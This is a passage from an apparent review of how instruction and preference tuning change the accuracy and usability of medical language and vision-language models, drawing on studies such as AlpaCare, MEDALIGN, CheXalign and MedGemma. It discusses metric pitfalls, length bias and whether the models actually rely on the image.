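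PMC-LLaMA's results in this table are a warning against relying on MedQA alone. Its MedQA score was within two points of Alpaca's, but its answers to patients were almost never better than the commercial models' answers, and its MMLU score was below the 25% expected from guessing.

### Requests about patient records

AlpaCare looks much less impressive in *MEDALIGN*, a study of what clinicians ask for when working with patient records. Fleming, Lozano and colleagues (2023) collected 983 different requests from 15 clinicians, such as "Summarize the most recent annual physical with the PCP" (primary care physician). They matched 303 of them to real records and had clinicians write reference answers.

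The researchers compared AlpaCare, Clinical Camel and Med42, all based on Llama 2, with Llama-2 Chat models of the same size. The medical models mostly scored lower. Three features of the comparison make this result hard to interpret.

Clinicians rated six general systems, whose answers were correct between 31.7% and 65.0% of the time, but the medical models got only automatic scores. BERTScore measures how close a reply is in meaning to the reference answer, and COMET also uses excerpts from the record. COMET's rankings of the general systems had a correlation of 0.37 with the clinicians' rankings, and BERTScore's had 0.34, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship. Two clinicians agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.44. But COMET was reliable mainly for large differences, such as GPT-4 against Vicuna. It didn't always rank two versions of the same model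 correctly, so it may also misrank a medical Llama 2 and Llama-2 Chat, which are similar models.

Llama-2 Chat is also not the model that Clinical Camel and Med42 started from. They started from the untuned Llama-2-70B, while Llama-2 Chat had already been through Meta's own instruction and preference tuning. The comparison is therefore between medical tuning and general tuning. It suggests that a hospital would have done better with Llama-2 Chat for this work, but it can't show that medical training destroyed an ability.

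The length of the records also matters. Fleming and colleagues argue that developers tune medical models for short exam questions. Only 17% of the requests in their study resemble such questions, while 68% involve finding and summarizing information in a record. The median record is about 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. GPT-4 got 60.1% of the requests right when it could read 32,000 tokens, and 51.8% when the researchers limited it to 2,048.

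That experiment shows that GPT-4 does better when given more of the record. It doesn't explain why the medical models did worse than Llama-2 Chat, because the researchers varied the length only for GPT-4. With both limited to 2,048 tokens, GPT-4 was 17 points ahead of Vicuna-13B, so length accounted for only about a third of the full gap between them. The medical models and Llama-2 Chat share a design and could presumably process similar amounts of text. Tuning on short texts may have made the medical models worse at using long ones. A researcher could test this by giving the medical models and Llama-2 Chat short and long excerpts for the same requests. If length is the cause, the gap between them should be wider on the longer excerpts.

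The finding is still plausible. Jeong and colleagues used much better matched comparisons and also found more losses than wins for medical models on clinical notes.

### Labelling conversations and sorting messages

Hospitals also use language models to put text into categories, and whether tuning appears to help can depend on which score is used. In *Understanding Clinical Cognitive Dialogues Using Large Language Models*, Arumugam, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) studied recordings of 33 appointments at which clinicians tested patients' memory and reasoning. Annotators gave each of 8,250 utterances one of 56 labels for its purpose, such as a yes-or-no question, an elaboration or a check that the patient has understood.

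The researchers tuned two models on 41,836 examples from public datasets, none of them clinical. They also trained the smaller model on a version of this data in which GPT-5-nano explained each answer. They then tested the models on labeling the utterances and predicting what the patient would say next. The table gives each model's best labeling result across three ways of prompting, and a BLEU score for its predictions.

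| Model | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 29.2 | 0.135 | 0.023 |
| with instruction tuning | 33.7 | 0.102 | 0.043 |
| with explanations in the training data | 42.3 | 0.151 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-30B | 43.9 | 0.194 | 0.025 |
| with instruction tuning | 48.0 | 0.175 | 0.041 |

Instruction tuning raised accuracy by about four points in both models but lowered macro-F1. For a single label, F1 combines recall $R$, the share of its true cases that the model finds, with precision $P$, the share of the model's uses of the label that are right:

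$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Suppose that 90 of 100 utterances are statements and 10 are checks of understanding. A model that correctly labels 63 of the statements and 8 of the checks, and mislabels the rest as the other type, has an accuracy of 71% and a macro-F1 of 0.58. A model that labels everything a statement has an accuracy of 90%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.47 because it never finds a check.

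Something similar probably happened here, and Arumugam and colleagues warn against treating the higher accuracy as progress on rare labels. The decline may not be limited to rare labels, because an average that weights labels by how common they are also fell, from 0.295 to 0.259 for LLaMA and from 0.414 to 0.407 for Qwen. The labels are also hard to apply, as the human annotators agreed on only 71% of them.

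LLaMA improved on both measures when the training data included explanations, so tuning did not have to cause the loss. The gain in predicting patients' words is less meaningful. Utterances in these conversations average about five words, so a model that learns to reply briefly can match more of them without understanding the patient any better.

A language model may be the wrong tool if the task is only labelling. RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller and older model, reached 68.1% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.266 after training on labelled utterances from other patients in the same set.

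In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (2025), Savage, Ma and colleagues found clearer gains from training on the task itself. They started with two instruction-tuned chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and trained each on a task with SFT, then DPO.

| Task and score | Llama 3: start / SFT / DPO | Mistral: start / SFT / DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a urinary tract infection (F1) | 0.63 / 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.73 / 0.97 / 0.97 |
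| Open-ended exam questions (% correct) | 7 / 28 / 36 | 22 / 33 / 40 |
| Summarizing discharge notes (1 to 5) | 4.11 / 4.21 / 4.34 | 3.93 / 3.98 / 4.08 |
| Choosing who should answer a message (F1) | 0.55 / 0.58 / 0.74 | 0.49 / 0.52 / 0.66 |
| Deciding whether a message is urgent (F1) | 0.81 / 0.79 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.87 / 0.85 |

Scores fell below their starting values only on urgency, by 0.01 to 0.03, and none of the drops was statistically significant. The paper gives Mistral's SFT score for choosing who should answer as 0.52 in one place and 0.58 in another.

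Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, whereas DPO gives a deeper grasp because it also uses bad answers. They didn't test that explanation. Their results do show that preference tuning need not reduce accuracy when the preferred answers are chosen for accuracy. For the exam questions and the messages, the preferred answer was correct and the rejected answer was wrong.

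Two of the gains need some caution. GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and graded the results, so the summary scores partly measure resemblance to GPT-4. Llama 3's starting score of 7% on exam questions is suspiciously low, a third of Mistral's. Part of its improvement may come from learning to give a single short answer, like those in the answer key.

### Infertility treatment: more accurate but less popular

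In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) describe a model that became more accurate but less usable, the reverse of what most reports of an alignment tax describe. They used 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China, and kept 821 for testing. The model had to write out its reasoning and then make five decisions: the type of infertility, the diagnosis, the treatment, the drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries, and the starting dose.

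They started from OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model built on Llama 3, and compared four methods:

- SFT trained the model on the hospital doctors' decisions, together with reasoning that ChatGPT-4o had written to lead up to them.
- DPO continued from the SFT model.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning, also continued from the SFT model.
- In-context learning left the SFT model unchanged and added treatment guidelines to the prompt, for use only when the model was unsure.

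In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same case, five in this study. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The reward was

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{type}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{treatment}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{regimen}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{dose}}$$

A dose within 25 units of the doctor's earned the full dose reward, and one within 50 units earned half. Suppose an answer has the right type and treatment, the wrong regimen and a dose 40 units off. It earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6. If the five answers average 0.5, training makes this answer and all its reasoning more likely, even though the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning makes sense.

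The table gives the results on the 821 test cases, in percent except for the dose error. The average covers the first three columns.

| Method | Type | Treatment | Regimen | Average | At least one diagnosis right | All diagnoses right | Dose error (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.6 | 73.8 | 63.7 | 76.7 | 87.5 | 16.1 | 43.9 |
| In-context learning | 90.8 | 74.8 | 59.4 | 75.0 | 87.2 | 16.1 | 48.4 |
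| DPO | 92.2 | 75.0 | 60.9 | 76.0 | 41.3 | 4.6 | 45.1 |
| GRPO | 92.6 | 76.5 | 62.4 | 77.1 | 89.4 | 20.3 | 44.9 |

GRPO had the highest average, but it led SFT by less than half a point. It got 22 more treatments right and 11 more regimens wrong. The gain on treatment was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

DPO more than halved the share of cases with a correct diagnosis. With two passes through the data instead of one, accuracy on treatment fell from 75% to 12%. The choice of preference pairs may partly explain these losses. In a preprint of the study, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) describe using the reference answer as the preferred one and the SFT model's own answer as the rejected one. But they deliberately included 300 cases that the SFT model got right, so some of the training would have pushed the model away from correct answers.

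Two specialists in reproductive medicine then compared SFT and GRPO answers on 100 cases without knowing which model had written which. They also chose the best of three answers: the two models' answers and the plan from the patient's chart. ChatGPT-4o had drafted reasoning to accompany the chart plan, and specialists had edited it.

| Specialists' judgement | SFT | GRPO | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
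| Diagnostic accuracy (1 to 5) | 4.04 | 3.99 | 0.21 |
| Quality of reasoning (1 to 5) | 4.17 | 4.08 | 0.07 |
| Feasibility of treatment (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.09 | 0.06 |
| Answers with unsupported content (%) | 18.5 | 15.0 | not given |
| Chosen as best of three (%) | 51.2 | 26.2 | below 0.001 |

The chart plan won the remaining 22.6% of choices. Liu, Long and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the models are better than doctors, since the models' answers were more complete than a typical chart entry.

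At face value, making the model more accurate made it less usable. The reward plausibly explains this. SFT had taught the model to imitate well-organized reasoning, but GRPO then rewarded only the final decisions, so nothing stopped the reasoning from getting worse.

The evidence for this is weaker than the 51.2% and 26.2% suggest. One specialist preferred SFT to GRPO in 77.5% of cases and the other in 54%, which is close to an even split, so most of the preference comes from one person. Both specialists also co-wrote the study. The preprint reported the differences in reasoning and feasibility as statistically significant (adjusted p-values of 0.048 and 0.045), but neither is significant in the published version. The paper now calls the clinical findings exploratory.

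The specialists' ratings were also almost unrelated to whether the decisions matched the chart. Treatment plans from the GRPO model got an average feasibility rating of 4.07 when the dose was exactly right and 4.10 when it was wrong. Either the specialists judged the plan as a whole and considered several doses reasonable, or good writing made a wrong dose hard to notice. Either way, a doctor's high rating is poor evidence that the details are correct.

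The small overall gain also hid a loss for one group of patients. GRPO correctly identified 25 more of the test's 483 standard IVF cases, in which eggs and sperm are mixed in a dish, but nine fewer of its 96 standard ICSI cases, in which a single sperm is injected into the egg. Doctors often choose ICSI because of a problem with the sperm, and the records contained sperm results only in free text, which may have made them harder for the model to use.

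### Knowing how common a condition is

A clinician may also want a rate instead of a single answer, for example the chance that a 45-year-old woman of a given weight has diabetes. Instruction tuning will probably reduce accuracy here because it often concentrates probability on one answer, which helps when one answer is right but hurts when the correct response is "12% yes, 88% no".

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of knowledge against ten sets of US statistics, several of them about health. The researchers asked questions such as whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, converted the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" into a rate, and compared it with survey data. A score of 0 means the model did no better than a simple baseline such as even odds, and 100 means its rates were indistinguishable from the survey's.

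Instruction tuning made no substantial difference. Some models got slightly better and others slightly worse. This is only weak evidence that tuning doesn't hurt performance, because the scores had little room to fall. The best model averaged 22 out of 100 on the simpler questions when asked this way.

The method could also hide a difference between base and tuned models. In the paper's illustration, "yes" and "no" together get only 4% of the probability, far below the 50% threshold that Guo and colleagues recommend. Asking the model directly for a percentage raised the best average to 41, so a fair test for an alignment tax should use both methods.

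### Which tasks are at risk

The table sorts the results by the kind of work.

| Task | Models compared | Accuracy | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exams | PaLM and Flan-PaLM | Higher at all three sizes | Not compared |
| Multiple-choice exams | Alpaca and AlpaCare | Level on MedQA, higher on MedMCQA | See next rows |
| Patients' questions | Alpaca and AlpaCare | Not scored separately against Alpaca | Much higher |
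| Patients' questions | Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM | Closer to consensus, errors about the same | Higher |
| Requests about long records | Llama-2 Chat and medical Llama 2 models | Mostly lower on automatic scores | Not rated |
| Labels with a clear rule | Chat models before and after SFT | Much higher | Not applicable |
| 56 similar labels | Two models before and after instruction tuning | Higher overall, lower macro-F1 | Not applicable |
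| Sorting patients' messages | Chat models before and after SFT and DPO | Little change with SFT, mostly higher with DPO | Not applicable |
| Treatment planning | SFT and GRPO | Very slightly higher | Probably lower |
| Health statistics | Base and tuned versions | No consistent change | Not applicable |

Only the PaLM and health-statistics rows clearly compare base models with their own instruction-tuned versions, and neither shows a general loss of accuracy. Tuning may reduce accuracy on calculation, since most of the base models Munjal and colleagues tested scored higher on MedCalc than their tuned versions.

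In each reported loss, the training gave the model little or no practice at the skill that got worse. Exam-style medical data contains few long records, the general instruction data had few examples of the 56 labels, and the infertility reward did not measure reasoning. This pattern comes from a handful of studies, and the result on long records has other possible explanations, but it suggests where to look first. Before using a tuned clinical model, a hospital can list what its work requires, check which requirements the training data covered, and focus its testing on the rest. For a model that sorts patients into treatments, that means reporting the number of correct cases for each treatment.

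## Checking a medical image model

A medical VLM needs three tests, because training can improve its results on one and worsen them on another. Short-answer VQA is the easiest to score, but it won't detect a missed fracture unless a question asks about one. A free-text report tests whether the model mentions the right findings without being asked. The third test checks whether the model's answers depend on the image, since a model can score well on a dataset of mostly normal livers by always answering that the liver is normal.

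### Better short answers, thinner reports

*Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of an extra round of training on two medical VLMs, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, each with about 7 billion parameters. Both had already been through medical instruction tuning, so the results don't measure how that tuning changed the base models. The researchers sampled 10,000 examples from each model's training data and used them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and nine versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected answers.

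The nine versions differ mainly in whether the model learns to reject a wrong answer, a damaged image paired with the right answer, or both. Two also add a term that directly rewards the model for giving the reference answer a high probability.

VQA accuracy is the average over two radiology datasets, SLAKE and VQA-RAD, and one pathology dataset, PathVQA. The models also wrote reports on 1,031 chest X-rays. A language model split each radiologist's report into single statements and checked them against the VLM's report. Completeness is the percentage of these statements that the VLM's report implies, and contradiction is the percentage it contradicts.

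| Training (what the model learns to reject) | LLaVA-Med: VQA | Report completeness | Report contradiction | HuatuoGPT-Vision: VQA | Report completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 15.83 | 11.90 | 49.1 | 21.81 |
| SFT | 41.0 | 10.96 | 13.64 | 51.9 | 21.91 |
| Text-Hallu (answer with errors added by GPT-4o) | 41.3 | 11.02 | 12.39 | 53.2 | 22.34 |
| Text-Hallu with added term | 42.0 | 13.12 | 11.03 | 51.7 | 22.36 |
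| Text-Noise (model's answer to a noisy image) | 39.0 | 17.70 | 11.99 | 51.1 | 22.50 |
| Text-Noise with added term | 40.6 | 13.13 | 13.63 | 52.4 | 22.05 |
| IRPO (the worst of the model's own 20 answers) | 39.0 | 18.33 | 12.00 | 52.7 | 22.10 |
| Image-Noise (noisy image) | 40.0 | 12.24 | 12.77 | 49.6 | 22.80 |
| Image-ROI (noise over the key region) | 41.0 | 11.34 | 13.23 | 52.4 | 22.21 |
| mDPO (cropped image, and the answer to it) | 41.9 | 12.75 | 11.98 | 50.9 | 21.51 |
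| MMedPO (GPT-4o errors, and noise over the key region) | 40.1 | 10.82 | 12.74 | 51.8 | 22.07 |

SFT raised LLaVA-Med's VQA accuracy by 2.3 points but cut the completeness of its reports by almost a third. Of every 20 statements in a radiologist's report, LLaVA-Med covered about three before SFT and two after. Seven of the nine DPO versions also made its reports less complete. The two exceptions, Text-Noise and IRPO, had the smallest gains in VQA.

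HuatuoGPT-Vision improved by 2.8 points on VQA after SFT, and its reports were as complete as before. So this kind of training doesn't always harm reports. The two models differ in their language models and in the 10,000 examples they trained on, and Kim and colleagues didn't test which difference mattered.

They warn that many of the changes are no larger than the variation between runs. The fall in LLaVA-Med's completeness is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in eight of the ten trained versions. DPO's advantage over SFT is less certain. The best DPO version beat SFT by about one point on each model, but the best of nine attempts would probably come out slightly ahead by luck.

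LLaVA-Med's results on 164 captions for other medical images differ from its results on reports. Text-Hallu raised the completeness of captions from 9.11 to 12.22 but lowered that of reports. Image-Noise cut contradictions in captions from 19.56 to 9.35, but completeness fell slightly. A model can avoid contradictions by writing less, so the two scores need to be read together.

Two experts also examined 40 captions and 40 reports from each of four versions of LLaVA-Med. They called an error severe if it misread the image in a way that could seriously mislead a diagnosis.

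| Version | Captions with severe / minor errors (%) | Reports with severe / minor errors (%) | Vague anatomy in reports (cases out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 82.5 / 7.5 | 82.5 / 15.0 | 9 |
| SFT | 85.0 / 15.0 | 77.5 / 17.5 | 24 |
| Text-Hallu | 50.0 / 30.0 | 57.5 / 35.0 | 22 |
| MMedPO | 67.5 / 17.5 | 60.0 / 35.0 | 14 |

DPO made severe errors less common, but at least half of the answers still contained one. Kim and colleagues write that SFT seemed to amplify errors in captions, although the number of captions with severe errors rose only from 33 to 34.

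The reports may have become less complete partly because the trained versions were vaguer (last column). They more often wrote something like "right lung" where the radiologist had written "right lower lobe", and the vaguer phrase doesn't imply the precise one. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because MMedPO was vague less often than SFT but its reports were no more complete.

### Training on the errors themselves

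Kim and colleagues then built 10,000 new preference pairs covering four kinds of error: the wrong type of scan, the wrong side or position, the wrong body part, and vague anatomy. GPT-4o changed only the relevant word in a correct answer, for example from "right" to "left". For image pairs, they looked for a second image that differed in the same respect, such as one with the disease on the other side.

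LLaVA-Med's VQA accuracy rose to between 45.4% and 45.6%, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier DPO version. Accuracy was almost the same whether the model was trained to reject wrong words, wrong images or both, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than the form of the loss. The largest gain was on questions about the type of scan, where accuracy rose from 49.8% to about 69%.

The test questions closely match the training pairs because the same keyword lists helped create the pairs and sort the questions into error types. Kim and colleagues also report only VQA results for the new models, so we don't know whether the targeted training fixed the problems in the generated reports, where LLaVA-Med had lost the most.

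*Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the weakness of ordinary DPO. DPO gives a whole answer one score, even if a single word such as "left" decides whether the answer is right. Developers also often use a reference answer as the preferred one. References tend to be shorter and more structured than the model's own answers, so the model can lower the loss by copying their style. In one experiment, the model learned to match the references' length without becoming more accurate.

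This fits some of Kim and colleagues' results. IRPO, the only one of their DPO versions in which the model wrote the preferred answer itself, produced LLaVA-Med's most complete reports. But Text-Noise, which used reference answers, also improved the reports, so style isn't the only factor.

FIRE-MPO, a method from Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues, edits and rewards only the medically important phrases in the model's own answer. It also trains the model not to favour the correct answer when noise hides the evidence in the image. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B, a general VLM. Closed questions have fixed options. For GREEN, a language model scores a report by comparing it with a radiologist's.

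| Training | SLAKE, closed (%) | SLAKE, open (%) | Reports (GREEN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 56.2 | 72.2 |
| DPO | 82.4 | 50.8 | 71.1 |
| FIRE-MPO | 81.3 | 60.3 | 76.2 |

Ordinary DPO raised accuracy on closed questions by almost 6 points and lowered it on open ones by more than 5.

### Better reports without new work from radiologists

Paying radiologists to compare thousands of reports is expensive. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead used reports that radiologists had already written in their routine work. For each chest X-ray, a model wrote four reports, and software scored them against the radiologist's. The highest-scoring report became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. The software compared only text, so the method didn't need a judge that could read X-rays.

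The researchers tried two scores, GREEN and BERTScore. BERTScore is a general measure of similarity in meaning. They trained the 8-billion-parameter CheXagent with five preference methods, and the newer, 3-billion-parameter CheXagent-2 with DPO only.

A model trained to raise its GREEN score should do better on GREEN, so Hein and colleagues also used CheXbert, a program that extracts 14 labels from each report, such as fracture or pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and checks whether the two reports agree. CheXagent's average CheXbert score rose from 47.9 to 54.6 with the best method. CheXagent-2's score rose from 55.1 to 56.4 with GREEN but was almost unchanged, at 55.0, with BERTScore.

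The BERTScore version of CheXagent-2 may also have become worse at rare findings. Its micro-F1, which pools all 14 labels so common ones count most, rose from 57.8 to 59.7. Its macro-F1, which counts every label equally, fell from 44.6 to 43.0, though the change was not statistically significant.

Report length was a serious problem for the older model. When Hein and colleagues chose the training settings by GREEN, DPO increased CheXagent's average report from 56 words to 140, mostly by adding repetition. They therefore divided the score by the report's relative length whenever it was longer than the radiologist's:

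$$\text{LC-GREEN} = \frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max(L_{\text{model}}/L_{\text{radiologist}},\ 1)}$$

A report twice as long as the radiologist's keeps half its score, and a shorter report gets no bonus. Choosing the settings by this length-adjusted score reduced the average report length to 69 words. When the researchers chose by GREEN, CheXagent-2's reports grew from 47 words to 61, close to the radiologists' average of 58, so the extra length may have been useful.

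Hein and colleagues then looked for an alignment tax on six other tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent for both starting models and some of the trained versions.

| Task | CheXagent: start | DPO with GREEN | KTO with BERTScore | CheXagent-2: start | DPO with GREEN | DPO with BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of the chest | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Yes-or-no finding | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 83.0 | 84.8 | 83.0 |
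| One disease | 62.8 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 65.5 | 66.7 | 65.9 |
| Several diseases | 69.0 | 68.7 | 68.5 | 83.9 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| VQA | 75.5 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 83.2 | 80.5 | 82.3 |
| Reasoning | 66.3 | 66.1 | 66.3 | 78.7 | 77.9 | 78.2 |
| Average | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 |

KTO is a preference method that needs each answer marked only as good or bad. Hein and colleagues conclude that the reports improved without a loss on other tasks, which is true on average. But the version of CheXagent-2 with the best reports lost 2.7 points on VQA, which gains on other tasks offset. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these six tasks, so the loss may be due to chance. LLaVA-Med showed the opposite pattern, as its short answers improved while its reports got worse.

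One radiologist examined three selected X-rays. In one of them, the trained CheXagent-2 found small pleural effusions that the original model had missed. No panel of radiologists evaluated the reports.

Writing style can also distort report scores. Google made MedGemma by training its general model, Gemma 3, further on medical text and images. *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives report-writing results for the version from before the final tuning stage, because the final version wrote more in Gemma 3's general style and the automatic score favours the style of the reference reports. A drop in such a score after instruction tuning may therefore not mean that the model interprets X-rays less accurately. A radiologist who read a sample of reports from before and after tuning would help settle whether it does.

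### Whether the answer depends on the image

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one trained by reinforcement learning on medical questions without images, and one trained the same way on questions with images. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. The researchers asked each model the same 400 questions, 100 from each of four datasets, with the right image, with another image from the same dataset, and with a plain grey square.

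| Version | Right image (% correct) | Wrong image (% correct) | Grey square (% correct) | Answers that changed with the wrong image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5 | 43.8 | 43.5 | 48.2 |
| Trained on text | 56.2 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| Trained on images | 58.8 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 39.8 |

Training on images raised accuracy by 2.3 points with the right image and by 5 points with the wrong one. Zafar and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves accuracy while weakening reliance on the image. But the 2.3-point gain is only nine questions, and both it and the difference between the two gains could be chance.

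The fall in the last column, from 48.2% to 39.8%, is less likely to be chance, but it is harder to interpret. A model that reads two X-rays correctly will give the same answer to both if neither shows a fracture. On VQA-RAD, the share of answers that changed fell from 43% to 29%, yet judged by accuracy, the model relied on the image more than before. The wrong image now lowered accuracy by 17 points instead of 9, and the grey square lowered it by 19 instead of 10.

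The best evidence for the researchers' conclusion comes from PMC-VQA, the dataset used to train the image-trained model. Accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with the right image and from 29% to 48% with a grey square. The model had evidently learned to guess many answers from the wording of the questions. This is a strong reason to include a test without images whenever the training and test questions come from the same source.

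The most striking result is on PathVQA, where the text-trained model got 56% of questions right with the correct images and 65% with the wrong ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 21 points worse with the correct images to 5 points better, so the result doesn't show that correct images reduced accuracy. PathVQA may also be a poor test, since MedGemma's developers removed it from their training data because of possible quality problems.

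A model's explanation doesn't guarantee that it used the image. When the image-trained model described something it saw, its final answer stayed the same with the wrong image 61% of the time, compared with 55% for the original model. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes a test in which models were asked whether a liver was normal but were shown a chest X-ray. The text-trained model noted that a chest X-ray is unsuitable for judging the liver, but still concluded that the liver was normal. The image-trained model declined to draw a conclusion. *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, by Moll, Graf and colleagues, also found among six VLMs that accurate answers and good explanations don't always go together.

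Papers define "image sensitivity" differently. Zafar and colleagues use it for the share of answers that change when the model is given the wrong image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) uses it for the share that stay the same, so a lower number is better there.

### General and medical models on the same images

In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) compared LLaVA with LLaVA-Med and Gemma 3 with MedGemma. The models had to detect brain tumours on MRI scans, pneumonia on chest X-rays, melanoma in photographs of skin, and a type of breast cancer in tissue images. Each task had 50 images with the disease and 50 without, and the researchers asked about each image in six ways.

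Medical training did not consistently help. On brain tumours, MedGemma's average F1 score was 83, compared with 70 for Gemma, but LLaVA-Med scored 25, compared with 66 for LLaVA. On breast cancer, MedGemma scored only 38, below Gemma. The LLaVA comparison is rough because the models used, LLaVA-1.6 and LLaVA-Med 1.5, differ in more than their medical training.

The way the question was asked made a large difference. MedGemma classified 56% of the chest X-rays correctly when "Pneumonia" was option A and "No Pneumonia" was option B, and 75% with the options swapped. Gemma gave no clear answer for 84% of the X-rays when asked directly whether the image contained pneumonia, but for only 1% with one of the multiple-choice prompts.

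Adding "Answer in one word" also changed the results. The table gives averages over the four diseases, and "refused" includes any reply that GPT-5.1 couldn't classify as a clear answer.

| Model | One word: correct / wrong / refused (%) | Free reply: correct / wrong / refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 45 / 34 / 22 | 45 / 35 / 20 |
| MedGemma | 68 / 32 / 1 | 36 / 27 / 38 |
| LLaVA | 58 / 42 / 0 | 17 / 11 / 72 |
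| LLaVA-Med | 52 / 48 / 0 | 47 / 42 / 11 |

With one-word answers, MedGemma was right in 68% of the cases it answered and Gemma in 57%. With free replies, the figures were 57% and 56%. So a four-word difference in the prompt can determine whether this pair of models shows a clear benefit from medical training.

F1 can be misleading here as well. On this balanced set, a model that calls every image diseased finds every true case and is right half the time, which gives an F1 of 67. LLaVA-Med got that score on four of the six pneumonia prompts, with 50% of its answers correct, so it had apparently given every X-ray the same diagnosis. Reporting the share of healthy images classified correctly would make this obvious.

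McLaughlin and colleagues also asked the models to describe each image and had GPT-5.1 make a diagnosis from the description alone. This raised Gemma's F1 on skin cancer by 23 points, to 65, and MedGemma's on pneumonia from 59 to 64. Some of the poor results therefore came from how the researchers asked for the answer, but results on breast cancer, the hardest task, stayed near chance.

A larger comparison, of 18 models on 12 datasets, found clearer benefits from medical training, at least for models used as released (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*). It measured diagnosis by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 50% is chance. For diagnosis, "light training" means training a small classifier on a frozen model. For VQA, it means training the connector and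 some LoRA weights. The table gives the general models' lead in points, with 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Diagnosis (AUROC) | VQA (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Both as released | −4 (−11 to 3) | −7 (−12 to −1) |
| General model after light training, medical model as released | 18 (5 to 31) | 9 (3 to 14) |
| Both after light training, on unfamiliar types of image | 5 (−1 to 11) | 6 (0 to 11) |

The second row can help a hospital decide whether to buy a medical model or adapt a general one. It doesn't show whether medical training did harm, because only the general models were trained on the task.

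The last row comes closer to measuring a loss from medical training. Medical models did slightly worse than general ones after both had the same further training on types of image that were rare or absent in the medical models' earlier training. Medical training may have made them less adaptable, but the evidence is weak because both intervals reach or cross zero and the pairs differ in more than medical training. The first row matters most for users who can't train a model, and there the medical models did better on VQA. Jeong and colleagues found mostly ties between medical and general models on images, but they tested only two older medical VLMs.

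### What MedGemma lost

The *MedGemma Technical Report* compares MedGemma with Gemma 3 models of the same size. The table gives some results for the 4-billion-parameter versions. Scores are percent correct, except for CheXpert, which uses macro-F1.

| Test | Gemma 3 | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 50.7 | 64.4 |
| CheXpert (findings on chest X-rays) | 32.6 | 48.1 |
| Skin conditions | 52.5 | 71.8 |
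| Tissue images | 37.1 | 69.8 |
| Eye disease from diabetes | 14.4 | 64.9 |
| College biology | 77.8 | 70.8 |

The medical gains are large, though some details of the testing probably exaggerate them. The developers removed randomness from MedGemma's answers on medical tests but left Gemma 3 at its default setting. Gemma 3's score on eye disease is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so part of MedGemma's 50-point gain there may come from learning how to answer. CheXpert is a better test because MedGemma had not trained on it. The 7-point loss in college biology could be chance because the test has few questions.

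MedGemma's developers tested its general ability on MMLU Pro (exam questions), Global MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages) and MMMU (questions about images), and report "only minor decreases" from Gemma 3. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3's scores on these tests as 43.6%, 54.5% and 48.8%. MedGemma's developers had mixed large amounts of Gemma 3's original training data into most of the image training, which may have limited the loss.

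MedGemma's results on the three benchmarks have been taken to suggest that it is suitable for work that also requires following instructions. But none of the benchmarks directly tests instruction following, which is where several recent general VLMs lost the most.

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares a newer medical model, KMed-31B, with Gemma-4-31B-IT, the general model it came from. KMed-31B was slightly worse at following exact instructions (2.7 points lower on IFEval) and using software tools (2.6 points lower on BFCL-v3 and 1.0 lower on another test). It gained 3.2 points on very hard science questions and less than a point each on MMLU-Pro and mathematics. On difficult health conversations, its score for expressing uncertainty appropriately doubled from 25 to 50. The developers also trained a version of Qwen3.8-27B, which improved on all six general tests.

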